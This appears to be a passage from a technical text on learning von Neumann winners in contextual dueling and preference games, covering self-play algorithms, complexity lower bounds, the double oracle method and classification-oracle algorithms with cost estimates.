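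*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, June 2026) proves that the latest strategies of two optimistic learners converge to an equilibrium for any sufficiently small fixed step size, even if there are many equilibria and some options have probability 0 in all of them. The proof gives no convergence rate, and no single rate can hold for all games. Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that for any number of rounds, there is a game with two options per player in which the latest strategy is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds.

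Lazarsfeld and colleagues traced the slowness to equilibria in which some option has a very small probability. Progress in each round is proportional to the variance of the payoffs under the current strategies. When nearly all the probability is on one option, this variance is close to zero, so even a much better option grows slowly from a tiny weight. They proved that the slowdown can be exponential in the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability. Their theorem is about two separate learners in games that need not be symmetric, so it doesn't contradict the faster rate for one learner playing itself.

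### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, is a much older form of self-play that uses no weights. Each player always chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock moves to paper for a few rounds, then to scissors, then back to rock. Multiplicative weights also ranks options by their total payoff so far, but it spreads probability across them instead of putting it all on the top option.

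Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average choices converge to an equilibrium, but her proof guarantees only slow convergence. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the rate it implies as t^(-1/(m+n-2)), where t is the number of rounds and the players have m and n options. If each has ten options, halving the guaranteed error takes 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(-1/2), which would mean that halving the error takes only four times as many rounds.

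The conjecture is false. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted it for the case where an adversary breaks ties between a player's equally good responses. This left open whether the conjecture could also fail without ties. Wang then found a game with ten options per player in which there are no ties after the first step and the error falls no faster than t^(-1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (October 2026) showed that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, again without ties.

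Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors in a larger matrix that satisfies P(b,a) = -P(a,b), so it is a valid preference matrix after rescaling. But Karlin's rate does hold for rock-paper-scissors alone, even with unequal margins, if both players start in the same way and break ties by the same rule. Each round of fictitious play needs only a best response, which is easy to find in some policy classes. Follow the perturbed leader, a randomised version, also needs only a best response each round, and it does achieve the rate of t^(-1/2).

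### Learning from duels alone

So far the learner has known the margins, or at least had estimates of them. A search engine that learns while it serves users sees only who wins each duel. Dudík and colleagues adapt self-play to this situation in an algorithm called Sparring Exp4.P, following a suggestion that Ailon and colleagues had made for dueling bandits without contexts. It runs two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm for ordinary rewards that, like multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for every policy. A round has four steps:

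1. A context arrives, and both copies observe it.
2. For each action, each copy adds up the weights of the policies that choose it in this context. It then draws an action at random, favouring those with more weight behind them.
3. The two actions duel. The copy whose action wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets -1.
4. Each copy estimates what each of its policies would have earned and updates all the weights. It divides the one reward it sees by the probability of the action it took, the same correction as the factor K² in the previous section.

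The two copies may start out identical, but they drift apart because they draw different actions and so see different rewards.

With probability at least 1 - δ, Exp4.P's total reward after T rounds is within 12√(KT ln(|Π|/δ)) of what the best policy in Π would have received, where K is the number of actions. This holds even when an adversary sets the rewards. Self-play needs a guarantee this strong because each copy's rewards depend on the other copy, which keeps changing.

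Here the regret is the total margin that the best single policy would have had against the learner's actions, averaged over the two copies. For any policy π, the first copy's total reward is almost as high as π's would have been against the second copy's actions, and the second copy's is almost as high as π's would have been against the first copy's actions. When we add these two comparisons, the copies' own rewards cancel, because one copy's reward is always minus the other's. So π's total margin against everything the two copies played is small. Apart from random variation, which the full proof also controls, the regret is of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)).

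The regret per round therefore falls as 1/√T. As in ordinary self-play, averaging the distributions that one copy used over all rounds gives an approximate winner. This is the adaptive method from the previous section, which uses a number of duels that grows with K instead of K².

The regret bound also holds if an adversary chooses the context and the preference matrix in every round. For example, a search engine's users may change their tastes with the seasons. There is then no fixed matrix M, and so no fixed von Neumann winner, but the bound still guarantees that no single policy in the class would have beaten the learner's choices by much over the whole period. The result about the average strategy, however, assumes that contexts and preferences come from a fixed distribution.

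In the fourth step, Exp4.P updates a weight for every policy in every round, so the time per round and the memory both grow in proportion to |Π|. Dudík and colleagues call the method impractical for extremely large policy classes.

### The cost of a round

Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, state Freund and Schapire's bound in a form that makes the cost easy to work out. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then after T rounds of multiplicative weights with N options, the average strategy is within

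ε = 3√(ln N/T)

of the best guarantee possible. If the payoff is the probability of winning a duel, the best guarantee is 1/2, so ε = 0.05 means winning at least 45% of duels against any policy. Solving for T gives 9 ln N/ε² rounds:

| Number of policies | Rounds that suffice | Weights to update per round | Updates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,300 | 10 | 83,000 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 1 million | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
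| 10¹⁷ (trees of depth 3) | 140,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²² |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 250,000 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁵ |

Going from ten policies to 2¹⁰⁰ multiplies the number of rounds by 30 and the work per round by about 10²⁹. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ weights per second would finish 250,000 rounds with a million policies almost instantly, but it would need about 40,000 years for a single round with 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

These figures don't include the work of calculating the payoffs. In every round, the learner has to run every policy on the recorded contexts to find out how each would have done against the current mixture.

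Better bounds on the number of rounds hardly help. The constant 3 is larger than necessary, and the argument about the sum of the weights lowers the bound from 250,000 rounds to about 14,000. An optimistic update can reduce the number further when ε is small. But even a method of this kind that needed only one round would have to update 10³⁰ weights.

Self-play's memory use is easier to reduce than its running time. Fortnow and colleagues consider a version in which the opponent answers each distribution with a single policy that is a best response to it. The weight of any policy then depends only on which opponents the learner has faced. With 2¹⁰⁰ policies, each opponent can be identified with 100 bits, so a list of all 250,000 takes about three megabytes, and the learner can calculate any weight from that list when needed. It still has to find the best response to its current distribution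 in every round, and if it can only do so by trying policies one by one, the search again takes about 10³⁰ steps.

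## How hard is the computation when the policy space has no exploitable structure?

Multiplicative weights, the update rule from the previous section, needs few rounds, but each round updates a weight for every policy. That could be a weakness of the method, or the problem itself could be hard. The answer depends on whether the task is to write a winner down, find one, or check that a proposed distribution is one. Suppose a program can compute the margin between any two policies, and the learner knows nothing else about the class.

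### Writing a winner down

A distribution over 2¹⁰⁰ policies consists of 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities, which no computer could store. But a short list of policies can do nearly as well. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that every two-player zero-sum game has a nearly optimal strategy that picks uniformly from such a list. Althöfer proved the same result independently. With N policies, it is enough for the list to have

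k > ln N/(2ε²)

entries, possibly with repeats. Drawing from the list then wins at least a share 1/2 - ε of duels against any policy in the class. (Here ε is a shortfall in the chance of winning, so the margin is at least -2ε.)

The proof draws the k entries independently from a von Neumann winner w:

1. Fix one opponent. Each entry has some chance of beating it, and because w is a winner, the expected value of that chance is at least 1/2.
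2. By Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values and not their variance, the average chance over the k entries falls ε or more below its expected value with probability at most e^(-2kε²).
3. There are N possible opponents, so by the union bound, the probability that the list does badly against at least one of them is at most N × e^(-2kε²). This is less than 1 if k > ln N/(2ε²).
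4. A random list therefore has a positive probability of doing well against every opponent, so at least one such list exists.

For N = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.05, the formula gives a list of about 13,900 policies. At 100 bits each, they take up about 170 kilobytes. With about 900 more entries, a list drawn at random from w fails with probability below 1%. The formula is useful only for large classes, since for ten policies it gives a list of 460.

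The proof doesn't give a way to find the list, because drawing it requires the winner we are looking for. There are about 2^1,390,000 possible lists, too many to try one by one. Self-play against a best-responding opponent does produce a suitable list. Fortnow and colleagues point out that the average of the opponent's responses is nearly optimal, as is the average of the learner's distributions. With the sharper bound from the previous section, about 13,900 rounds are enough for 2^100 policies, which matches the length of the list in the sampling proof. Finding each best response remains the obstacle.

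An exact winner can need far more policies than an approximate one. Suppose that 2¹⁰⁰ - 1 policies are arranged in a circle and that each always beats the half of the others that come next clockwise. The even mixture of all the policies ties with every policy, and it is the only von Neumann winner, by the uniqueness theorem of Laffond and colleagues for games in which all margins between different options are odd integers. The exact winner therefore uses all of the policies, about 10³⁰. But an even mixture of just 11 policies, spaced evenly around the circle, wins at least 5/11 of duels (about 45%) against any opponent, because no opponent beats more than six of the 11.

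Exact winners can also mix only a few policies, as they do among the search rankers. A learner can't tell in advance whether a huge class has such a small winner, but a moderately long list of policies is always enough to win 45% of duels.

### Finding one when a program computes the payoffs

Complexity theorists study games whose matrix is too large to write out but whose entries a small Boolean circuit can compute. Policy classes fit this description. For decision trees of depth 3, the matrix has far too many entries to list, but a one-page program can estimate any of them from recorded duels.

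A winner can be hard to find even when a short program computes the margins. For example, a puzzle with 100 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the variables, and each can be treated as an option. An option that meets all the conditions always beats one that doesn't, and all other pairs tie. If the puzzle has a solution, the margin by which it beats any distribution equals the probability that the distribution draws a non-solution. An approximate winner that loses to no option by more than 0.1 must therefore draw a solution at least 90% of the time, so anyone who can find one can solve the puzzle.

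Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable. The preferences in the puzzle contain no cycle, since they can be represented by giving solutions a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. The difficulty comes from the size of the policy class.

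#### Exact values

The published results for general zero-sum games concern the value of a game, which is the payoff each side can guarantee. Computing the value exactly from a circuit that computes the payoffs is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the length of the input. Exponential time is enough to write out the whole matrix and solve a linear program. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, and this holds without assuming that P ≠ NP.

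The hardness proof turns a long computation into a game. Player one names a possible entry in the record of the computation, such as "cell 7 contains a 1 at step 12". Player two names a rule, such as "if these three cells have these contents at step 11, then cell 7 contains a 1 at step 12". Player one gains 1 if the entry is the rule's conclusion and loses 1 if it is one of its premises, and a small correction adjusts the payoff for the number of premises. Ianovski (2018), in *DVALUE for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, adapts this proof to games in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and a formula decides who wins.

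If player one spreads the probability evenly over the entries that occur, it at least breaks even against every rule. Player two can also name the condition that the computation accepts its input, and player one loses slightly against this condition if the computation doesn't accept. The game's value is therefore at least 0 exactly when the computation accepts, and a short program can run for exponentially many steps before accepting.

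However, the value barely differs between the two cases. When the computation doesn't accept, playing the true entries evenly loses at most one divided by their number, so the value is at most that far below 0. With exponentially many entries, the difference is too small to matter to anyone choosing a policy. The result rules out a fast exact method, but it doesn't show that finding a winner to within 0.1 is equally hard.

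#### Approximate values

Fortnow and colleagues proved that approximating the game's value to within a fixed error is complete for a class called promise-S₂ᵖ. A problem in this class is like a dispute before a referee with limited time. One advocate argues for "yes" and another for "no", and each submits a short document. The advocate for the correct answer has a document that convinces the referee whatever the other submits. "Promise" means that borderline inputs, here games whose value is too close to the threshold in question, don't count.

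Approximating the value belongs in this class because of the small-support theorem. Suppose the question is whether the value is clearly above or clearly below 0.6. Each advocate submits a short list of strategies for one of the players, and the referee checks whether the average payoff when the two lists play each other is above 0.6. If the value is clearly above 0.6, some list for the maximising player averages more than 0.6 against any opposing list. Conversely, any dispute of this kind is a game whose strategies are the documents, with value 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

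Fortnow and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a short, nearly optimal list. It uses randomness and an NP oracle, a subroutine that determines in one step whether a puzzle has a solution. The algorithm never returns a wrong answer, though with small probability it reports failure. Problems that can be solved this way form the class ZPP^NP.

The algorithm runs multiplicative weights and, as in the previous section, calculates weights from the list of past opponents instead of storing them. The remaining difficulty is drawing a policy with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose each policy has a number of lottery tickets proportional to its weight. Checking whether a ticket belongs to a policy is easy, so finding a valid policy-ticket pair is an NP problem. A known method uses the oracle to draw one of these pairs uniformly at random, which selects each policy with the right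 probability. A moderate number of draws can approximate the whole distribution, and the oracle can also find a policy that beats those draws.

Approximation is therefore at least as hard as NP, but not much harder. A fast algorithm for NP problems would also let us approximate solutions to these games quickly, but computing exact values would still take exponential time. Removing the randomness from the algorithm may be difficult. Fortnow and colleagues show that doing so would settle a long-standing open question about how large circuits must be for certain hard problems.

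### From the value of a game to the winner of a preference game

These results don't apply directly to preference games, because the value of a preference game is always 0 and needs no computation. A learner wants the winner, and one can show that finding it is just as hard by turning an arbitrary game into a preference game. The argument below is derived here and isn't stated as a theorem in these papers.

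In a game of hide-and-seek, the hider chooses left or right, the seeker looks left or right, and the seeker scores 1 for finding the hider and 0 otherwise. The value of this game is 1/2. Now suppose both players hide and seek at once, so each option is a place to look and a place to hide. A player's margin is half of their score as seeker minus half of the other player's score as seeker. "Look left, hide right" beats "look left, hide left" by 1/2, because both players look left and only the one hiding there is found. The four options form a cycle in which each beats the next by 1/2 and ties with the one opposite. Every von Neumann winner looks left half the time and hides left half the time. Given such a winner, one can calculate that the seeker succeeds half the time, which is the value of the original game.

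The same construction works for any game A with payoffs between -1 and 1. An option is a pair (i,j), where i is a row and j a column of A, and the margins are

P((i,j),(i′,j′)) = (A(i,j′) - A(i′,j))/2.

Swapping the two pairs flips the sign, so P is a valid preference matrix. Let w be a von Neumann winner of P, and let p and q be the distributions of the rows and columns it draws. Let A(p,j′) be the average payoff of p against column j′, and A(i′,q) the average payoff of row i′ against q.

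1. Since w loses to no pair on average, A(p,j′) ≥ A(i′,q) for every i′ and j′. The payoff that p guarantees is therefore at least as high as the best that any row can get against q.
2. The row player can't guarantee more than the value v of the game, and the column player can't hold every row below v. So p guarantees at most v, and the best row gets at least v against q.
3. Both numbers must therefore equal v. This makes p and q optimal strategies for A, and A(p,q) = v.

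If w is an approximate winner to within δ, the two numbers in step 1 can differ by up to 2δ. Both v and A(p,q) lie between them, so A(p,q) is within 2δ of v.

The program that computes P calls the program for A only twice, so it stays short. A fast method for finding approximate winners of preference games would therefore also solve the promise-S₂ᵖ-complete problem of approximating the value of any game whose payoffs a circuit computes. For exact winners, the method has to give the winner in a form from which one can calculate A(p,q) exactly. No method can always do this in polynomial time, because it would solve an EXP-complete problem.

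### When best responses are free

In the puzzle example, the hard part is finding a best response. The best response to a non-solution is a solution, and always playing that solution is a von Neumann winner. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) removes this difficulty by giving the learner two oracles. One returns the payoff for any pair of options. The other takes a list of opponents with their probabilities and returns a best response. Each answer takes one unit of time, but the learner also needs time to write the list.

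Given an oracle that returns a best response in one step, an algorithm can approximate an equilibrium of any game with N options per player in time of order √N, and no algorithm can do better on every game. Both bounds hold up to logarithmic factors. Without the oracle, the time needed is of order N. Even with the oracle, the time is still exponential in the length of a policy's description.

Multiplicative weights still needs no more than 13,900 rounds with 2¹⁰⁰ policies, but its distribution covers every policy from the start, so the learner can't write it down as a list for the best-response oracle. A random sample from the distribution would be short enough, but to draw it the learner would have to find the policies with large weights. An NP oracle can find them because it can answer questions about how the payoff program works, whereas a best-response oracle accepts only lists of opponents.

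#### Why the bound holds

Hazan and Koren rely on a result about searching for a peak when heights must be looked up one at a time. Each option is a string of d bits, so N = 2ᵈ, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. A landscape gives each string a height so that every string except the single peak has a higher neighbour. Moving repeatedly to a higher neighbour always leads to the peak, but the path may pass through exponentially many strings. Aldous showed in 1983 that no search method can reliably avoid such a long search on every landscape, and Aaronson improved the bound in 2006. In the worst case, even a randomised method has to look up the heights of about 2^(d/2)/d² strings.

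Hazan and Koren build a game in which the best-response oracle only takes one step uphill. The game's value is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the height of the peak is even or odd, so approximating the value requires finding out which it is. The construction from the previous subsection would turn this game into a preference game, but it pairs rows with columns, which squares the number of options. A bound of √N for the original game therefore becomes only the fourth root of the number of options in the preference game. For 2¹⁰⁰ options, that is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, which a modern computer can easily handle.

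A direct derivation gives a much stronger bound. Use the same landscape, but let the higher string always beat the lower one and let strings of equal height tie. This is a preference game, and Hazan and Koren's argument carries over:

1. The peak beats every other string, so it is a Condorcet winner. An approximate winner to within 0.1 has to draw it at least 90% of the time, so finding an approximate winner means finding the peak.
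2. Suppose the learner asks for a best response to a list that doesn't contain the peak. The highest string on the list has a higher neighbour, and that neighbour beats everything on the list. The oracle can therefore always answer with a string on the list or next to it. If the list does contain the peak, the peak is a best response.
3. Each string that the learner writes down thus reveals at most its own height and the heights of its d neighbours. If the learner could find the peak after writing down far fewer than √N strings, it would beat the bound for hill-climbing.

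The result is a lower bound of order √N/(log N)³ for preference games themselves. The preferences again contain no cycle, because height is a score that agrees with every duel. The oracle always gives a correct best response, but in this game a best response may be only slightly better than what it responds to.

#### How to reach the square root

A simple way to climb the hill faster is to look at about √N random strings first and start from the highest. Probably no more than about √N strings are higher than that one, and each step moves to a higher string, so the climb takes at most about √N steps.

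Hazan and Koren's algorithm extends this idea to all games. It tracks the leaders, which are the options that have at some point been the best response to the opponent's past play. If there are at most about √N leaders, the algorithm can run a version of multiplicative weights on the most recent ones. If there are more, a random sample of slightly more than √N options probably includes one of the last √N leaders to appear, and competing with that option is enough until the number of remaining leaders is small. The algorithm runs both methods in parallel and shifts weight to whichever is doing better. To limit the computation in each round, it updates only a few randomly chosen weights.

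The table compares the length of a list that wins at least 45% of duels with the order of the time needed to find one when best responses are free:

| Number of policies | Policies in the list | √N |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ (trees of depth 3) | 7,800 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 13,900 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁴⁶ (trees of depth 6) | 67,000 | 10⁷³ |
| 2¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ (network with 10,000 parameters) | 22 million | 10^24,000 |

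An ordinary computer can run a few hundred million steps within seconds, so the lower bound is no obstacle for trees of depth 3. For trees of depth 6, it rules out any general method, even after dividing by the logarithmic factors. The guarantee for Hazan and Koren's algorithm is also much weaker than the figures in the last column, because it has large constants. For 2¹⁰⁰ policies, ε = 0.05 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula gives about 10²⁶ rounds.

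The bound assumes that the learner can use nothing about the policies except these two oracles. It does not apply to a learner with a classification oracle, which accepts arbitrary costs for the actions in each context and not only lists of opponents. The difficulty also depends on how the contexts are generated. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) adapts Hazan and Koren's argument to contexts chosen by an adversary that can make no context more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed reference distribution. A learner that has to commit to a policy before it sees the context then needs time of order 1/√σ, up to logarithmic factors. If the contexts are independent draws from the reference distribution, σ is 1 and this obstacle disappears.

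### The double oracle method

The double oracle method is a popular way of solving large games with best responses. For a preference game it works as follows:

1. Start with a list that contains one policy.
2. Compute the margins between the policies on the list and find a von Neumann winner of this small matrix by linear programming.
3. Find a best response to that winner in the whole class.
4. If the best response doesn't beat the winner, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

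In games that aren't symmetric, each player has its own list and its own best-response oracle, which is why the method is called double oracle. When the method stops, no policy in the class beats the current mixture, so the mixture is a von Neumann winner of the full game. Stopping once the best response wins by at most ε gives an approximate winner.

Take the earlier cycle in which a beats b by 0.6, b beats c by 0.2, and c beats a by 0.2. If the list starts with a, the best response is c. The winner of the list containing a and c is c, and the best response to c is b. With all three on the list, the linear program gives a, b and c weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and no policy beats this mixture. If the class had a million policies and none of the others beat the mixture, the method could still stop with three policies on the list, without computing most of the matrix.

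*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) reports that the double oracle algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of iterations in practice, even in games far too large to enumerate. Researchers have used variants of it for StarCraft and for Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the board game. In the worst case, however, the algorithm can need exponentially many iterations.

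Zhang and Sandholm prove this with a game in which both players pick a number from 0 to n - 1 and the higher number wins. A win is worth 2 points if the winning number is exactly one higher than the other, and 1 point otherwise. Halving these payoffs gives a preference game with margins of 1 and 1/2. The highest number beats all the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the list starts with 17, the best response is 18, because it earns 2 points instead of 1. The winner of the list {17, 18} is 18, so the next best response is 19, and the method keeps adding one number at a time until it reaches n - 1.

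From a random start, the method takes about n/2 iterations on average, or 6 × 10²⁹ if n = 2¹⁰⁰. Accepting an approximate winner doesn't help, because until the very end the best response beats the current winner by the largest possible margin. The game also has a short description. A machine whose number of states is proportional to the number of bits can compute the payoff by comparing the two numbers bit by bit. The winner is a single policy, so a small support doesn't guarantee that the method will find it quickly.

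Random guesses would help here, as they do in hill-climbing. The highest of 2⁵⁰ random numbers is typically about 2⁵⁰ below the top, so starting there reduces the iterations from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁵.

How the oracle chooses among equally good responses can matter even more. Zhang and Sandholm also consider a version in which every win is worth the same, so any higher number is a best response to the current winner. If the oracle always returns the next number up, the method is as slow as before. If it picks at random among all the higher numbers, it typically skips half of those that remain, and even starting from 0 it reaches the top of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers after about 70 iterations on average. This may partly explain why the method does well in practice, where a trained opponent has no particular tendency to be the weakest one that still wins.

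The method can also be slow because an equilibrium has a large support. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, one player chooses a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. In any exact equilibrium, both players randomise over all 2ᵏ strings. The method adds at most one string per player in each iteration, so it needs exponentially many iterations to find an exact equilibrium. But it gets within ε of one after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε, however long the strings are. The exponential delay therefore affects only exact solutions in this game, whereas in the game of naming the higher number it affects approximate solutions too.

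### Checking a proposed winner

Suppose someone proposes a list of 13,900 policies as an approximate winner of a class with 2¹⁰⁰. A single policy that beats the list by too much is enough to disprove the claim, and anyone can verify this by computing 13,900 margins. Proving the claim requires ruling out every policy in the class, which means knowing how well the best response does.

In the puzzle example, suppose the proposed distribution always sets every variable to false, and that this assignment breaks one of the conditions. Any solution to the puzzle would beat the proposal with certainty, but if there is no solution, all options tie and the proposal is a von Neumann winner. Confirming that it is a winner therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and no known general method for doing so avoids exponential time.

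Tests against random opponents provide only weak evidence that no policy beats the list. If none of a million randomly chosen policies beats it, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three policies in a million do. In a class of 2¹⁰⁰ policies, about 4 × 10²⁴ could still beat it. If a puzzle has only one solution, just one option beats the proposal, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

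Two proposed winners can also be tested against each other. With 13,900 policies on each list, this requires about 190 million margins, which is feasible. If one list beats the other by more than the allowed error, the loser is not an approximate winner. But the list that won may still lose badly to a policy on neither list.

If we ignore the time needed to compute best responses, checking whether a candidate is a winner takes a single call to the best-response oracle, but finding a winner can still take time of order √N. In the hill-climbing game, for example, the learner can check whether a string is the peak by asking for a best response to it, but it may have to check an enormous number of strings before finding the peak.

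In practice, the best response is often only approximate. For very large games, versions of the double oracle method train an opponent by reinforcement learning instead of computing the best response exactly. If the trained opponent beats the proposed mixture by 0.2, the mixture's exploitability is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. If the opponent fails to win, either the mixture is close to a von Neumann winner or the training was not good enough to find the mixture's weakness, and the result of the duel alone doesn't show which.

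## Which kinds of structure make the winner computable?

The lower bound of order √|Π| applies to a learner that can access only the margins and best responses of its policies. A contextual learner has more information, because each duel between two policies reduces to a duel between two actions in one context. Dudík and colleagues use this fact to find an approximate winner using computation that grows with ln|Π| instead of a power of |Π|, but their method needs a stronger subroutine than a best-response oracle.

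### The classification oracle

The subroutine takes a list of m contexts and a cost for every action in each, and returns the policy in Π with the lowest total cost. If the contexts are examples and the actions are labels, this is the problem that ordinary classification software is designed to solve, with some mistakes counting more than others. Dudík and colleagues therefore call the subroutine a classification oracle.

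Finding a best response is one use of this oracle. In the earlier example with three contexts and three actions, suppose the learner has recorded one duel in each context. A beat B in the first, C beat A in the second, and B lost to C in the third. As before, each recorded duel counts as K² = 9 or -9, to make up for the pairs the learner didn't try.

If the opponent mixes "always A", "always B" and "always C" equally, it plays B a third of the time in the first context, so choosing A there has an expected payoff of 9 × 1/3 = 3, or a cost of -3. In the second context C has a cost of -3, and in the third B has a cost of 3. All other costs are 0. Among the constant policies, "always A" and "always C" have the lowest total cost, at -3 each. If every mapping is available, the policies with the lowest total cost choose A in the first context, C in the second and either A or C in the third, for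 a total of -6.

The oracle also accepts costs that no opponent could produce, such as a random cost for every action in every context. Both algorithms below depend on such costs, which a best-response oracle can't handle because it accepts only lists of opponents.

### A smaller version of the game

The estimated matrix M̂ is |Π| × |Π|, but the learner computed all of its entries from only m duels. Dudík and colleagues therefore rewrite the game in terms of what policies do on the recorded contexts. They describe each policy π by a vector v(π) with mK entries, one for each pair of a recorded context and an action. The entry is 1/√m if π takes that action in that context and 0 otherwise, so v(π) has Euclidean length 1.

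A second object, the matrix B, holds the recorded duels. It has one K × K block per context along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block contains the value K² or -K² in the position of the pair that duelled, and its other entries are 0. Multiplying these together gives the estimated margin from before:

M̂(π,ρ) = v(π)ᵀ B v(ρ).

A mixture of policies corresponds to the weighted average of their vectors. Apart from the factor 1/√m, the entries of that average are the probabilities of each action in each recorded context. The set of all such averages is the policy hull, C, and the problem becomes

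max over w in C of min over u in C of wᵀBu.

This game is bilinear, meaning that the payoff is linear in each of w and u when the other is fixed. For the decision trees of depth 3 with ten actions, 1.6 million duels were enough, so w and u have 16 million entries each and B has 1.6 million nonzero entries. The original matrix had more than 10³⁴ entries.

The difficulty now lies in the policy hull C, which can have as many corners as there are policies. Standard methods for solving games assume that each player chooses from a simpler set, such as all probability vectors. However, a linear function over C reaches its minimum at a corner, and every corner is a policy, so the classification oracle can find it.

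### Follow the perturbed leader

The first algorithm, SparringFPL, is a form of self-play in which two copies of follow the perturbed leader play each other on the recorded duels. In each round, each copy does the following:

1. For every action in every recorded context, it adds up the costs that the action would have incurred against the opponent's past policies.
2. It adds a fresh random number to each of these mK totals.
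3. It gives the totals to the classification oracle and plays the policy that the oracle returns.

After N rounds, the approximate winner is an equal mixture of the N policies that the first copy played.

Without the random numbers, this would be fictitious play, which can converge extremely slowly. The random numbers make it unlikely that one more round changes which policy has the lowest total, so a copy does almost as well as if it had known the opponent's next policy before choosing its own. They have to be large enough for this but small compared with the totals. Dudík and colleagues draw them uniformly between 0 and K²√(N/2), a bound that grows more slowly than the totals, which can grow in proportion to N.

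The error after N rounds is of order K²√(m/N), ignoring a smaller term. Keeping it below ε therefore takes about K⁴m/ε² rounds. Since m is of order (K²/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ), the number of oracle calls is of order (K⁶/ε⁴) ln(|Π|/δ).

### Projected gradient descent

The second algorithm, ProjectedGD, keeps a single vector w in the policy hull and improves it step by step:

1. Ask the oracle for the policy u that does best against w.
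2. Move w a small distance in the direction Bu, which is the direction in which w's payoff against u rises fastest.
3. The new point z will usually lie outside the policy hull, so no mixture of policies corresponds to it. Replace it with a point in the hull that is close to z.

The output is the average of all the vectors w.

Step 3 is the hard one because the hull has so many corners that the closest point in it is difficult to find exactly. Dudík and colleagues approximate this point with more oracle calls. Their procedure starts with v at the previous w. It calls the oracle to find the policy furthest in the direction from v to z, then moves v a small fraction of the way towards that policy. It repeats this many times and returns the average of its points, which is in the hull because each move is towards a policy.

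Suppose there is one context with two actions, so the hull is the line segment between (1,0) and (0,1). The current point is v = (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient step gives z = (0.9, 0.3). The direction from v to z is (0.4, -0.2), so the oracle returns the first policy, and a step of one tenth moves v to (0.55, 0.45). After more steps v reaches about (0.8, 0.2), where the direction to z is (0.1, 0.1) and both policies lie equally far along it. If v passes that point, the oracle returns the second policy and v moves back, so v stays near (0.8, 0.2), the point of the segment closest to z.

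If the outer loop runs N₁ times and each projection takes N₂ calls, the error is at most 2K²/√N₁ + 4K²/√N₂. Setting both numbers to 36K⁴/ε² makes this bound equal to ε. Each round of the outer loop needs one call for the best response and N₂ for the projection, so the total number of calls is of order K⁸/ε⁴. The size of the policy class affects only the number of duels the algorithm needs. The number of steps depends instead on distances between points in the hull, which are at most 2 because every policy vector has length 1.

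### What the two algorithms cost

Suppose K = 5, ε = 0.1 and ln(|Π|/δ) = 100, which means about 10⁴² policies for a 5% risk of failure. Ignoring constants, (K²/ε²) × 100 gives 250,000 duels.

| | SparringFPL | ProjectedGD |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the number of oracle calls | (K⁶/ε⁴) ln(\|Π\|/δ) | K⁸/ε⁴ |
| Calls in the example, ignoring constants | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁹ |
| Time at one second per call | 500 years | 120 years |
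| Calls with the constants from the proofs | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |

These algorithms run in polynomial time, not counting the work inside the oracle, but that doesn't make them practical, since halving ε multiplies the number of oracle calls by 16. ProjectedGD has the better formula when K² is well below ln(|Π|/δ), as it is here, but its larger constants cancel the advantage.

Storage is a smaller problem. The mixture can contain as many policies as there were oracle calls, and 3.9 billion policies at about 140 bits each take up about 70 gigabytes. A random sample of a little over 20,000 of them does nearly as well, by the sampling argument from the previous section.

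Most of the calls are needed because the data contain only one duel per context. Each duel counts as K² or -K², so the entries of B are large, and the bound for ProjectedGD contains their size to the fourth power. If an automatic judge compared all pairs of actions in every recorded context, the entries of B would lie between -1 and 1, and the step Bu would have a length of at most √K instead of K². The same proof would then give K²/ε⁴ calls, ignoring constants. In the example, that is 250,000 calls, which would take about three days at one second per call.

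A learner that also serves users can explore for m rounds and then use the resulting mixture in all later rounds. The exploration costs up to m in regret, and the later rounds cost about K√(ln(|Π|/δ)/m) each. Choosing m to balance the two gives a total regret over T rounds of order

K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln(|Π|/δ))^(1/3).

With the same numbers and a billion rounds, this is about 14 million. Sparring Exp4.P, which updates a weight for every policy, has regret of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)), or about 700,000. The fast algorithms therefore have about 20 times as much regret, and Dudík and colleagues had no fast method with close to the best possible regret.

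### Why this doesn't contradict the lower bound

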